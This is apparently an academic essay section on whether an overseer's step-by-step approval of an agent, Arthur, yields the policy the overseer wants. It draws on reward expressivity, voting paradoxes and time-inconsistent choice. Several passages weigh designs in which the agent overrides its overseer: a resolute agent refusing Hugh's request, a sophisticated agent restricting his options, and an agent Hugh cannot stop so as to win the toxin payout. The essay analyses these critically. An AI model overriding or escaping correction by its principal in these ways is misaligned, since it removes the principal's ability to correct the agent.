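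Hugh can get around the problem by choosing either left-left or right-right. For any policy that doesn't randomise, scoring its actions 0 and all others −1 makes it the only optimal one, provided every state can arise. Since Hugh is indifferent between left-left and right-right, he loses nothing if Arthur finds the best policy. But Hugh has to compare whole policies to make the choice, and he then uses the ratings only to communicate it. The ratings also misrank the other policies. If he scores left 0 and right −1, right-right comes last, below the mixed policies he dislikes. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because an agent in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy.

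### Half of the possible rankings

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish three things an overseer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. The corridors are examples for acceptable policies and policy orderings. For trajectories, suppose Arthur orders Hugh's lunch from café A or café B on each of two days, and Hugh wants variety. If café A scores a, café B scores b, and the second day counts γ times as much as the first, then A-A and B-B have the same combined value as A-B and B-A, namely a + b + γa + γb. The scores therefore can't rank both varied sequences above both repetitive ones.

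Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies need not tie, but each must beat every unacceptable one. This helps if Hugh would accept anything except right-right. Making the three acceptable policies tie would force right-right to tie with them, but scoring left slightly higher in both corridors puts right-right alone at the bottom. The looser standard doesn't help if he wants the same side in both corridors. Left-left and right-right would each have to beat both mixed policies, so their values would have a larger sum than the mixed policies' values, which the equation rules out.

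In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) counted the policy rankings that Markov rewards can produce in a case with two states and two actions. The states can be pictured as two rooms, left and right. The agent starts in either with equal probability and chooses at each step which room to be in next. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. There are four policies that don't randomise: always go left, always go right, stay put, and switch every time. They can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, and Markov rewards can produce 12 of them. Fixing "always right" above "always left", to remove a symmetry, leaves 12 rankings, of which Markov rewards can produce 6.

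Working out the values shows where the others go. For any Markov reward in this example,

½ V(always left) + ½ V(always right) = ¾ V(stay) + ¼ V(switch)

So "always left" and "always right" can't both rank above the other two policies, or both below them. This excludes 8 of the 24 rankings. The unequal weights exclude another 4, including the ranking that goes, from best to worst, "always right", "switch", "always left", "stay".

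Abel and colleagues tested larger cases with an algorithm that compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action, and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures are clearly not confined to contrived cases, but random sets are not a sample of what people want, so the experiment can't measure how often a real overseer would have this problem.

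A ranking that no Markov reward can express may still split into separate verdicts. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express putting one aim strictly before another, as Hugh put safety before price when he chose a boiler. He could still compare the actions in each context without scoring them. In the corridor case, what Hugh wants in one context depends on what Arthur does in another, and a better way of scoring single actions doesn't remove that dependence.

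### Letting verdicts depend on the past

Markov reward is a narrow form of local approval, since Hugh's ratings can also depend on the past. If each delivery passes through both corridors, he can approve either side in the first and then only the same side in the second. The deliveries he approves in both corridors are then the ones he wants.

Many ordinary aims need some such memory. Skalse and Abate mention an agent that collects two kinds of reward and has to make the smaller total as large as possible, so that its best choice may depend on how much of each it already has. The same goes for an overseer who dislikes risk and would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, since whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on earlier gains. Other aims need information that isn't in the history at all:

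| What Hugh wants | What he must know to rate the next action |
|---|---|
| At most five lunches from the expensive café | How many Arthur has ordered there |
| Never the same café two days running | Yesterday's café |
| Equal shares for two charities | How much each has received |
| Always a way back to the start | Which moves can be undone |
| The same treatment for two applicants, only one of whom will apply | What Arthur would do with the other one |
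| At most a 1% chance of being late, all told | What Arthur would do in other circumstances |

Hugh has to give many more ratings if his verdicts can depend on the whole history. Suppose Arthur chooses between two cafés on twenty working days. If Hugh's verdict ignores the past, he gives two ratings. If it can depend on every earlier lunch, there are 2²⁰ − 1 contexts and more than two million ratings. A rule against repeating yesterday's café needs only three contexts (the first day, after café A and after café B) and six ratings. So Hugh can keep the number of ratings small if he knows in advance which feature of the past matters. But he learns this by thinking about what he wants from the whole sequence, and rating one action at a time was meant to spare him that.

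*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) arranges 17 ways of stating an objective in a hierarchy by the policy rankings each can express. *Reward machines*, which track a limited set of features of the history, as a rule about yesterday's café does, are more expressive than Markov reward. Scoring complete histories is more expressive still, and ranking the policies directly can express any ranking by definition. The researchers suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general.

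Some policy rankings can't be expressed even by scoring complete histories. Subramani and colleagues consider an overseer who wants a certain history to have at least some minimum probability, and doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that minimum. If this history scores higher than the others, making it more likely always raises the expected score, so the score can't express the overseer's indifference above the threshold.

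A total risk budget has the same form. Tomorrow Hugh has a meeting, and the weather is equally likely to be wet or dry. A shortcut saves ten minutes but has a 1.5% chance of making him late in either weather, and he will accept a total risk of 1%. Taking the shortcut only in wet weather, or only in dry weather, carries a risk of 0.75%. Taking it in both carries 1.5%, and never taking it leaves the budget unused. If Arthur doesn't randomise, the two best policies are therefore the ones that use the shortcut in only one kind of weather. On a wet morning, however, Hugh can't learn from the history what Arthur would have done on a dry one. The original corridor problem is the same, because each delivery goes down only one corridor.

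Choosing at random doesn't make the verdicts separable either. Arthur could use the whole budget by taking the shortcut with probability two thirds in both kinds of weather. But if Hugh's ratings make the shortcut and the long way equally good, taking the shortcut every time is also optimal. Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors: no Markov reward makes playing all three with equal probability the only optimal policy.

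Hugh can permit the shortcut only in wet weather and rate actions accordingly. But he must first divide the budget between contexts, which again means choosing between whole policies. The problem is easier to fix for an aim such as keeping a way back, because Hugh needs a map of the environment but not a forecast of Arthur's other choices. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can express such an aim in any one known environment, but no single reward does so in all environments.

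### A panel that approves each step

An overseer may also be a group. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara decide together whether Arthur should commission a new roof, new windows and new heating. They can afford any two of these jobs, but all three would bankrupt them.

| | Roof | Windows | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's favourite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben's favourite | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara's favourite | No | Yes | Yes |
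| Majority on each job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three voters rank commissioning every job last. But if each votes on each job according to their favourite plan, every job passes two to one and Arthur commissions them all.

In *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998), Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour showed that a combination can win in this way even if nobody voted for it. They add that voters need not prefer some other combination. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) credits Lacy and Niou with the stronger result that the winner can be every voter's least favourite. Brams and colleagues also found a real case of their paradox in the votes that 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County cast on 28 propositions in 1990.

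The paradox needs at least three yes-or-no questions. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, explains why by identifying the rules that a majority outcome always satisfies when every voter satisfies them. These are the rules that break down into conditions on at most two questions each. If the outcome violated a two-question condition, a majority would have voted for each of the two answers that together violate it. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who would then have violated the condition too. Three majorities may have no voter in common, so the outcome can violate a three-question condition such as "not all three jobs" even when every voter satisfies it.

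If the panel votes on one job at a time and sees each result, it can avoid the disaster. Once the roof and windows have passed, all three members vote against the heating. Members who foresee this know that voting for the windows effectively means voting against the heating. If they vote on all the jobs at once, they have to guess the other results.

The members' wishes in this example are not *separable*, meaning what they want on one question depends on the answers to others. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. According to the paper, voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues.

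Even if wishes were separable, some disagreements would remain. Suppose a panel of five votes on three questions, and each member wants to get her way on as many as possible. Two members want yes on everything, and each of the other three wants yes on only one question, a different one for each. Every question passes by three votes to two. Yet those other three members, a majority, each disagree with two of the three results and would rather have all three reversed. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) studies this situation, known as *Anscombe's paradox*.

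Whether the panel has made a mistake depends on what it is trying to achieve. Three yeses match the members' wishes nine times in total, and three noes only six. Brams and colleagues prove that voting question by question always selects the combination with the most matches overall. That suits a panel that wants to maximise total agreement, but not one that wants its decision to survive a majority vote against the alternatives. (Majority votes between alternatives can also run in a circle.)

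### Adding up aims with different time preferences

A panel could add up numerical ratings instead of counting votes. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and the panel all maximise expected utility, and the panel is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the panel's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate prove similarly that one Markov reward can replace several only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them.

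Sums split into parts, so separate ratings might now seem safe. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that they are not if the aims discount the future at different rates. In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two aims together gives these totals:

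| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans. Each aim by itself is consistent over time, although the resulting behavior looks like present bias.

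Pitis proves that adjusting the weights can't solve the problem in general if the weights ignore the past. A combined preference with such weights can't meet four conditions for all possible discount rates: maximising expected utility, remaining dynamically consistent, being indifferent between plans that are equally good for every aim, and giving every aim some influence. If two plans are equally good for play, the combined preference can rank them only by how good they are for work, so it has to discount the future at work's rate. If two plans are equally good for work, it has to use play's rate. It can't do both unless the rates are equal.

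Making the weights depend on history fixes this. After each day, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each aim, not the whole history.

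After ten days, the weight on work relative to play is about 357 times what it was at the start. One person who wants to stop procrastinating may accept that, but on a panel it would leave the impatient members with almost no say. Pitis also objects that full dynamic consistency lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. He proposes a compromise in which current preferences gradually replace the inherited weights.

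He tests this on an agent whose taste shifts over the first ten days from constant play to occasional play. If the agent ignores the inherited weights, it plays for five days and then one day in every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. If it keeps 90% of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for fourteen days and then plays one day in every ten, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.200.

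## Verdicts that change with time or as risks resolve

The agent that kept postponing work was trying to combine two aims, but an overseer with a single aim can have the same problem if his verdict on a choice depends on when he gives it.

Suppose Hugh has won a meal at a restaurant. He can have lunch on day 10, which is worth 10 to him, or dinner on day 11, which is worth 15. Arthur has to choose between them on the morning of day 10. Hugh has *present bias*: he counts immediate rewards at full value and later ones at half. On day 0 both meals are in the future, so lunch is worth 5 and dinner 7.5, and Hugh wants dinner. On day 10 lunch is immediate and worth 10, while dinner is still worth 7.5, so he wants lunch. His preference has changed even though he has learned nothing new and the meals are the same.

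A constant rate of discounting would not have this effect. If each day of waiting reduced a meal's value by 10%, dinner would be worth 13.5 on day 10 against 10 for lunch, and on any earlier day both figures would be smaller in the same proportion, so dinner would stay ahead. But experiments surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that people and other animals often switch to preferring a small early reward over a larger later one shortly before the early one arrives. Someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement can therefore choose one more small indulgence each time she could put money aside.

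### A white ball

Hugh's verdict can also change because a risk has resolved. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. One ball will be drawn from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If it is orange, Hugh gets nothing. If it is white, Arthur can either take $1 million for Hugh or accept a gamble with 10 chances in 11 of $5 million and otherwise nothing. The draw is at nine o'clock, and at 8:55 Hugh says which option he wants Arthur to take if the ball is white.

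At 8:55, a plan to gamble gives Hugh a 10% chance of $5 million (11% × 10/11), and a plan to take the million gives him an 11% chance of $1 million. Like most people, he prefers the 10% chance of $5 million. Then a white ball comes out, and he would much rather have the million for certain than gamble. Preferences like these, named after the economist Maurice Allais, break the consistency condition, because adding the same 89% chance of nothing to both options reverses Hugh's preference.

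Hugh can't avoid this conflict by becoming bolder once he sees the white ball. Suppose an orange ball paid $1 million instead of nothing. Planning to take the million after a white ball would then guarantee Hugh $1 million, while planning to gamble would leave a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer the certainty. So at 8:55 Hugh wants Arthur to gamble if orange pays nothing, and to take the million if orange pays a million. But after a white ball, the two games offer the same options. If he judges only those options, he makes the same choice in both games and abandons his plan in one of them.

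### Three agents for an inconsistent overseer

Economists distinguish three ways of dealing with such reversals, and Arthur could be built to follow any of them. A *naive* chooser follows her present verdict without foreseeing that it will change. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her later verdicts and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. A *resolute* chooser keeps to the plan she ranked best at the start, even when she no longer likes it.

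The differences show up most clearly if Hugh has one more option at the start. On day 0, let Arthur be able to swap the prize for a fixed dinner on day 11, which is worth only 12 but which nobody can change afterwards. And at 8:55, let him be able to take a ticket instead of entering the draw. The ticket pays $1,000,001 if the ball is white and $1 if it is orange. Hugh still likes the 10% chance of $5 million better than this ticket. (Lotito describes a similar ticket, with smaller sums, from the philosopher Edward McClennen.)

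| How Arthur works | Type of chooser | The meal | The urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Hugh in each context | Naive | Keeps the choice open, then books lunch (10) | Enters the draw, then takes the million |
| Predicts Hugh's later verdicts | Sophisticated | Swaps for the fixed dinner (12) | Takes the ticket |
| Follows the policy Hugh ranked first at the start | Resolute | Keeps the choice open, then books dinner (15) | Enters the draw, then gambles |

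An Arthur who asks Hugh in each context behaves like the naive agent only if Hugh doesn't foresee his own change of mind. The first row assumes that Hugh approves of keeping the choice open because he expects to have the better dinner. If he foresaw the change, he would approve the swap, and Arthur would behave like the sophisticated agent.

By the standards of day 0, naive choice gets Hugh a meal worth 5 when the swap would have given him 6. It does even worse in the urn case, where entering the draw and then taking the million leaves him a dollar poorer than the ticket would have, whichever ball is drawn. Hugh would have rejected that result at any time, even though Arthur did what he wanted at every step.

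Sophisticated choice avoids this loss, but it gives up the 15 for a 12. It can also turn out worse than naive choice, as the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999. Suppose Hugh owns a bottle of wine that is worth 4 if he drinks it this year, 6 in the second year, 10 in the third and 16 in the fourth, and that he always counts later value at half. In the third year he would drink it, because 10 now beats half of 16. If he foresees this in the second year, he would drink it then, because 6 now beats half of 10. If he is sophisticated, he foresees all this in the first year and drinks the wine at once for 4, because waiting is worth only half of 6. If he is naive, he plans to wait for the fourth year but gives in during the third and gets 10. If he is resolute, he waits until the fourth year and gets 16.

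A sophisticated agent also has reason to restrict what Hugh can do later. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions milder devices, such as a pension scheme that people can leave only with a month's notice, or a promise to a friend. Such restrictions can be sensible, but people usually choose them for themselves. If Arthur arranges them based on a forecast, Hugh may find on day 10 that his assistant has been removing his options.

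Resolute choice does best by the standards of the start, but it means overruling Hugh when the time comes to act. On day 10 he asks for lunch and Arthur refuses. If a white ball comes out, Hugh asks for a sure million but has a 1-in-11 chance of ending up with nothing. The outcome also depends heavily on when the start was. If Hugh had first switched on Arthur on the morning of day 10, the same resolute agent would have booked lunch and stuck to it.

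In a footnote to *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito (2007) mention a further difficulty for people, who must find a way to force themselves to be resolute. Software can store the plan and execute it. It is harder to say whether Hugh should want this.

### No plan that stays best

It would be nice to have a plan that Hugh ranks first at the start and goes on ranking first. Vigna (2021), in *Tail optimality and preferences consistency for intertemporal optimization problems*, studies investors who can't have one. Her main example is an investor who maximises

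E[X] − α · Var[X]

where X is final wealth, E[X] its average, Var[X] its variance and α a measure of how much she dislikes variance. The variance equals E[X²] − (E[X])², and the square of an average can't be split into separate scores for separate outcomes.

Suppose Hugh scores a policy by its average payoff minus α times its variance, with α = 0.2. A fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, he gets nothing. If it lands heads, Arthur can collect either 10 or 4 for him. Before the toss, a plan to collect 10 has an average of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 5 = 0. A plan to collect 4 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Hugh therefore prefers the plan to collect 4. Once the coin has landed heads, no variance remains, and he prefers 10. A resolute Arthur would stick to the earlier plan and give up the extra 6, which is a good reason not to assume that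 the earlier verdict is always wiser.

Vigna separates two properties that an investor might want. A plan is *globally tail-optimal* if, from every later date and level of wealth, the rest of the plan is the best one for the problem she then faces. An investor is *globally preferences-consistent* if at every date she takes the first action of the plan that is then best. When backward induction works, the two come together. In the time-inconsistent problems Vigna studies, they don't coexist, and each type of chooser pays for this differently:

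- The resolute investor has both properties at the first date and, in general, at no later one.
- The naive investor is preferences-consistent throughout, but what she does is not the best plan from any date, because she drops each plan as soon as she has taken its first step.
- The sophisticated investor has neither property with respect to her original objective. Her behaviour is optimal for a different one, which in the mean-variance case is the average of an exponential utility function.

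The last of these is awkward if Arthur predicts Hugh's later verdicts, because he then avoids reversals by acting as an agent would for someone with different preferences.

In the formulas Vigna collects for a market with one safe and one risky asset, the naive investor holds e^(δ²τ) times as much of the risky asset as the sophisticated one, where τ is the number of years left and δ is the risky asset's extra return divided by its volatility. If the extra return is 6% a year and the volatility is 15%, δ is 0.4, and with ten years left the naive investor holds about five times as much. The resolute investor's holding depends on when she started and how rich she was then, so two resolute investors with the same wealth and the same α can hold different amounts today.

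Vigna's general theorem covers objectives that add a convex function of average final wealth, such as the square in the mean-variance case. Under a technical condition, she proves that a globally tail-optimal plan can exist only if that function is a straight line, in which case all three investors do the same thing. She excludes preferences that change with time, so the theorem doesn't apply to the restaurant example. No plan is best on both days there anyway, because dinner is best on day 0 and lunch is best on day 10.

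She doesn't recommend one approach for everyone. In a comparison she cites, van Staden, Dang and Forsyth adjusted the three strategies to give the same average final wealth. The resolute strategy then had the lowest variance and the highest median, but a greater risk of very bad results.

### Which verdict counts?

The economist Peter Hammond illustrated reversals with a man considering an addictive drug. His first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it harms him, his second is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to carry on. The naive chooser becomes an addict, the sophisticated one never starts, and the resolute one starts and stops in time, if he can. Hardly anyone would want Arthur to defer to the addict's preference just because it came last. In the coin example, though, the later verdict is plainly better, so neither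 "follow the first verdict" nor "follow the last" works as a general rule.

Hammond's own rule is to judge each choice by the consequences still ahead. After a white ball is drawn, the orange balls can't affect what happens next, so they shouldn't affect what Arthur does. Hammond derived the main axioms of expected utility theory from this rule and a requirement that plans and actions agree. These axioms include independence, which Allais preferences violate. On his view, Hugh's preferences between the plans were already defective at 8:55. The lost dollar supports this view, and so does a question of Raiffa's, which is whether Hugh's choice after a white ball is drawn should depend on what an orange one would have paid. Most people's first answer is probably no.

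Lotito's review shows what it costs to keep the Allais preferences anyway. Hugh has to give up dynamic consistency, and so go back on some of his plans, or give up at least one of two other conditions:

- *Reduction*: he judges a plan only by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes.
- *Consequentialism*: he judges the options in a context as he would if the whole problem had started there.

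A naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. A sophisticated agent gives up reduction, because it refuses to enter the draw even though Hugh would accept the same 10% chance of $5 million as a single lottery ticket. A resolute agent gives up consequentialism.

Mark Machina, another economist, argued that consequentialism is the one to drop. A risk a person has already run is, in his words, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The girl wins the toss. The boy points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and asks for another toss. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance. If she considered only what lies ahead, her position after the toss would be the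 same as before it, and she would have to keep tossing forever.

Hammond's defenders usually answer that "no treat after a fair toss" and "no treat without one" are different outcomes. If she describes them separately, she can follow Hammond's rule and keep the toss. This seems right about the treat, but if Hugh may count any feature of the past as part of an outcome, Hammond's rule no longer forbids anything.

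Machina's reply defends an overseer who, with the white ball in front of him, still sees the gamble as part of the original 10% chance and still wants it. This overseer's verdicts don't conflict, so if Arthur asked him in each context and reminded him of the terms of the draw, Arthur would end up following the policy the overseer ranked first. Step-by-step approval can therefore work for someone who violates the consistency condition. But the Hugh who asks for the million at 9:05 doesn't feel that way about the risks he has run, and Machina gives Arthur no reason to ignore him.

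McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier do give one. They hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, even when this leads to an action that doesn't best serve them. In some situations, an agent that sticks to its plans does better than one that reconsiders. The resolute agent got the better dinner without paying for a swap. The argument's weakness here is that "better" means better by the standards of day 0, and on day 10 Hugh would rather have had an agent that gave in.

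### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka invented a case without this weakness. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and she doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep it. The rules exclude outside incentives and tricks such as hiring a hypnotist.

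By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking would only make her ill. She can foresee this, so she expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. A person who could rely on herself to drink would get the million. Unlike the dinner, this is good by her standards at both times, since she is still glad to be rich in the afternoon.

Suppose the billionaire makes Hugh a similar offer. The billionaire will inspect Arthur's program at midnight and pay Hugh if Arthur is then set to burn $1,000 of Hugh's money the next afternoon. If Arthur asks Hugh what to do in each context, or acts on predictions of Hugh's later verdicts, he fails the inspection, because in the afternoon Hugh will tell him not to burn anything. If Arthur follows the policy Hugh ranked first at the start, he passes, and Hugh is $999,000 better off.

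This works only if Hugh can't stop Arthur in the afternoon. If he can, the billionaire will predict that he will, and won't pay. Christiano wanted approval-directed agents partly because the overseer could always approve a correction, and here that ability costs nearly a million dollars. But mistakes in an agent's instructions are more common than offers like the billionaire's, so the ability is probably worth keeping.

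Gauthier and McClennen hold that rationality requires the person who adopted the plan to drink the toxin. Many philosophers find this absurd and take it as evidence against their view. Michael Bratman tried to keep resoluteness for cases of temptation without extending it to the toxin case. Under his *no-regret condition*, a person has reason to keep to a plan if, looking back when it is over, or at suitable stages along the way if it has no end, she would regret having abandoned it.

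The condition gives the right verdict on the dinner. By the evening of day 11, lunch is over and Hugh would wish he had waited, so Arthur should hold out against him on day 10. The condition also rules out drinking the toxin, since someone who has just been ill for nothing won't be glad she drank it. But it is less helpful with the urn. If Arthur gambles after a white ball, Hugh will be delighted 10 times in 11 and bitterly sorry the other time, and the condition doesn't specify how to weigh these reactions against each other.

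Regret can also have causes other than bad planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Massimo, who can have a long massage now or a short one later. Like many people, he cares more about future pleasures than past ones. If he takes the long massage, he will regret it as soon as it is over, because the short one would still be ahead of him. This is no reason to choose the short one. Bratman allows that regret is sometimes misguided, and doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute rule.

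Applied to an agent, the no-regret condition gives a fourth design, in which Arthur predicts what Hugh will think afterwards and follows whichever verdict matches. This looks attractive for everyday temptations, but Arthur's own actions can shape Hugh's later view. If the drug left its user contented with his addiction, an Arthur built this way would not object to it.

### Professor Procrastinate

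Whichever verdict counts, Hugh still has to decide what to assume about later actions when he rates an early one. Philosophers have debated this question for decades, mostly using an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, the editor would find a less qualified but reliable reviewer, which would be better than getting no review. The debate is over whether he should accept.

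*Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say no. They judge accepting by what would actually happen if he accepted, and no review would appear. *Possibilists* say yes, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, and nothing prevents him from writing the review except himself.

Both positions have unwelcome consequences. If the professor takes the possibilist's advice about the invitation and then behaves as expected, he brings about the worst of the three results. Actualism lets him use his laziness as an excuse for turning down a job he could do. It also implies that he can be obliged to do the whole of something but not one of its parts. Jackson and Pargetter acknowledge that he ought to accept and write, since that is the best thing he could do, and yet ought not to accept.

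Hugh's two kinds of judgment can differ in this way. Without changing his mind, he can rank the policy "accept, then write" first and still rate "accept" below "decline" when he considers it alone, because he expects that he wouldn't write after accepting.

For Douglas Portmore, what the professor should do depends on what he can *secure* now, through the intentions and other attitudes currently under his control. If a firm resolution today would get the review written, he should make it and accept. If he would put the review off no matter what he resolved today, then accepting and writing isn't among his present options, and he should decline. If he could make an effective resolution but won't, the actualists tell him to decline, whereas Portmore tells him to make the resolution and accept.

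The right continuation for Hugh to assume therefore depends on how Arthur works. If Arthur will ask him again on day 10, Hugh can't secure the better dinner on day 0. He should then assume that keeping the choice open leads to lunch, which is worth 5 on day 0, and approve the swap, which is worth 6. If Arthur can store a policy and will keep to it, Hugh can secure the better dinner by choosing a policy that leads to it. He should then assume that keeping the choice open leads to that dinner, and reject the swap.

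### What people do about their own reversals

John Hey and several co-authors have tried to find out which of these types people are. Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision problems in three sets of four. One problem had the same form as the urn with the ticket. The students could take a ticket that paid £31 with probability 25% and £1 otherwise, or enter a draw with a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. A student with Allais-type preferences looks naive if they enter the draw and then take the £30, resolute if they enter and gamble, and sophisticated if they take the ticket.

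According to Hey and Lotito, people in such experiments change their answer to a repeated question 25–35% of the time. So the researchers also had each student bid for the right to play each problem, and then found which type best fitted all 24 of the student's choices and bids. The best fit was naive for 25 students, resolute for 20 and sophisticated for 5. Among the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, which is what makes the types differ, the best fit was naive for 15, resolute for 12 and sophisticated for 1.

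Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 people in Rome. Each participant split €40 between two options with known odds. Chance then picked one of the options, and the participant split the money on it between two more. They did this 27 times with different odds, and the researchers paid them for one round chosen at random. The researchers added a *myopic* type, who treats each decision as if it were the last. (Some authors, Lotito among them, use "myopic" to mean naive.)

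An example they calculate shows how the task tells the types apart. With odds of 60 to 40 throughout, a naive and a resolute person with the same attitude to risk both first put €25.55 on the likelier option. If it comes up, the resolute person puts €18.33 of this on the likelier option in the second round, as planned, while the naive person reconsiders and puts only €12.78 there.

This time most participants looked resolute, but the classification is uncertain for 35 of the 71, because no type fitted them significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the other 36, 61% were classified as resolute, 17% as sophisticated, 17% as myopic and 6% as naive.

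In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with unknown odds, which students in Bari had to estimate from an animated box of coloured squares. Half of the 116 students played for money. Caferra and colleagues did not include a separate naive type, but they allowed for people who maximise expected utility and so have no reversals to deal with.

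| Experiment | People | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 50 | 50% | 40% | 10% | – | – |
| Hey and Panaccione | 71 | 13% | 55% | 23% | 10% | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | 58 | – | 36% | 2% | 5% | 57% |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | 58 | – | 24% | 0% | 9% | 67% |

The share of naive choosers varies so much between the first two experiments that it may depend more on the tasks than on the people. Hey and Lotito had their students spend fifteen minutes practising and bidding on each set of problems, and suspect that this helped some of them form a plan and stick to it. Sophisticated choosers are a minority in every experiment, even though economists usually assume that people with inconsistent preferences are sophisticated. So if Arthur planned around Hugh's later verdicts, he would probably be doing something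 Hugh doesn't do for himself.

All of these experiments concern risk, and the two decisions in each problem came close together with no temptation in between, so the results tell us little about how people handle present bias. They also don't settle which verdict Arthur should obey. Hey and Panaccione suggest that if most people are resolute, the state may have less need to protect them from their own inconsistency, but only if the preferences people start with are their true ones. Hey and Panaccione admit that they don't know whether this is so.

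## Cyclic and incomplete verdicts

Hugh's verdicts can cause trouble even if they never change, because they can form a cycle. Suppose he is choosing between three laptops. A is the lightest and slowest, C is the heaviest and fastest, and B is in between. He can't notice the difference in speed between A and B, or between B and C, so he goes by weight and prefers A to B and B to C. But C is noticeably faster than A, and he cares more about speed than weight, so he prefers C to A.

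Hugh owns laptop C. A dealer offers him B in exchange for C and a dollar, and Hugh approves because B is worth over a dollar more to him. The dealer then offers A for B and a dollar, and finally C for A and a dollar. Hugh approves both trades, and now he has his old laptop back and $3 less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example with three computers to explain the *money pump*, a series of trades that takes money from someone with cyclic preferences and returns them to where they started. Arthur would carry out every trade, since Hugh rates each one above refusing. Each context offers only two actions, which Hugh ranks without hesitation, so no single rating reveals the cycle.

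The proof that step-by-step approval yields the best policy assumed transitive preferences, which excludes cycles like Hugh's. But cycles arise easily when small differences are ignored. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, so for her health she prefers one lump to two and two to three. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, though, and prefers three to one. Someone who picks whichever option is better in most respects can also have cyclic preferences, for the same reason that a panel's majority votes can be cyclic.

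### Seeing the trades coming

If a refusal ends the trading, Hugh can protect himself by looking ahead. He knows he would accept the last offer, so accepting A in the second trade would leave him with C and $3 less. He would rather keep B, so he refuses the second trade. He still makes the first trade, because he is willing to pay a dollar for B, and stops there.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found that this defence fails against a persistent dealer. Suppose the dealer calls three times and repeats any offer that Hugh refused. The result then depends only on how many trades Hugh makes:

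| Trades | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | C |
| 1 | B, $1 poorer |
| 2 | A, $2 poorer |
| 3 | C, $3 poorer |

Hugh prefers each result to the one above it. He will therefore accept on the last call, whatever he owns by then. On the second call, he knows that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing, so he accepts. The same reasoning applies to the first call. Even though he foresees all of this, he ends up with C and $3 less.

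Hugh's policy passes the one-deviation test in every context, and he predicted the continuation correctly each time. Yet he would prefer the policy of refusing every offer. When preferences are not transitive, a policy that no single change can improve may still be worse than one that differs from it in several places.

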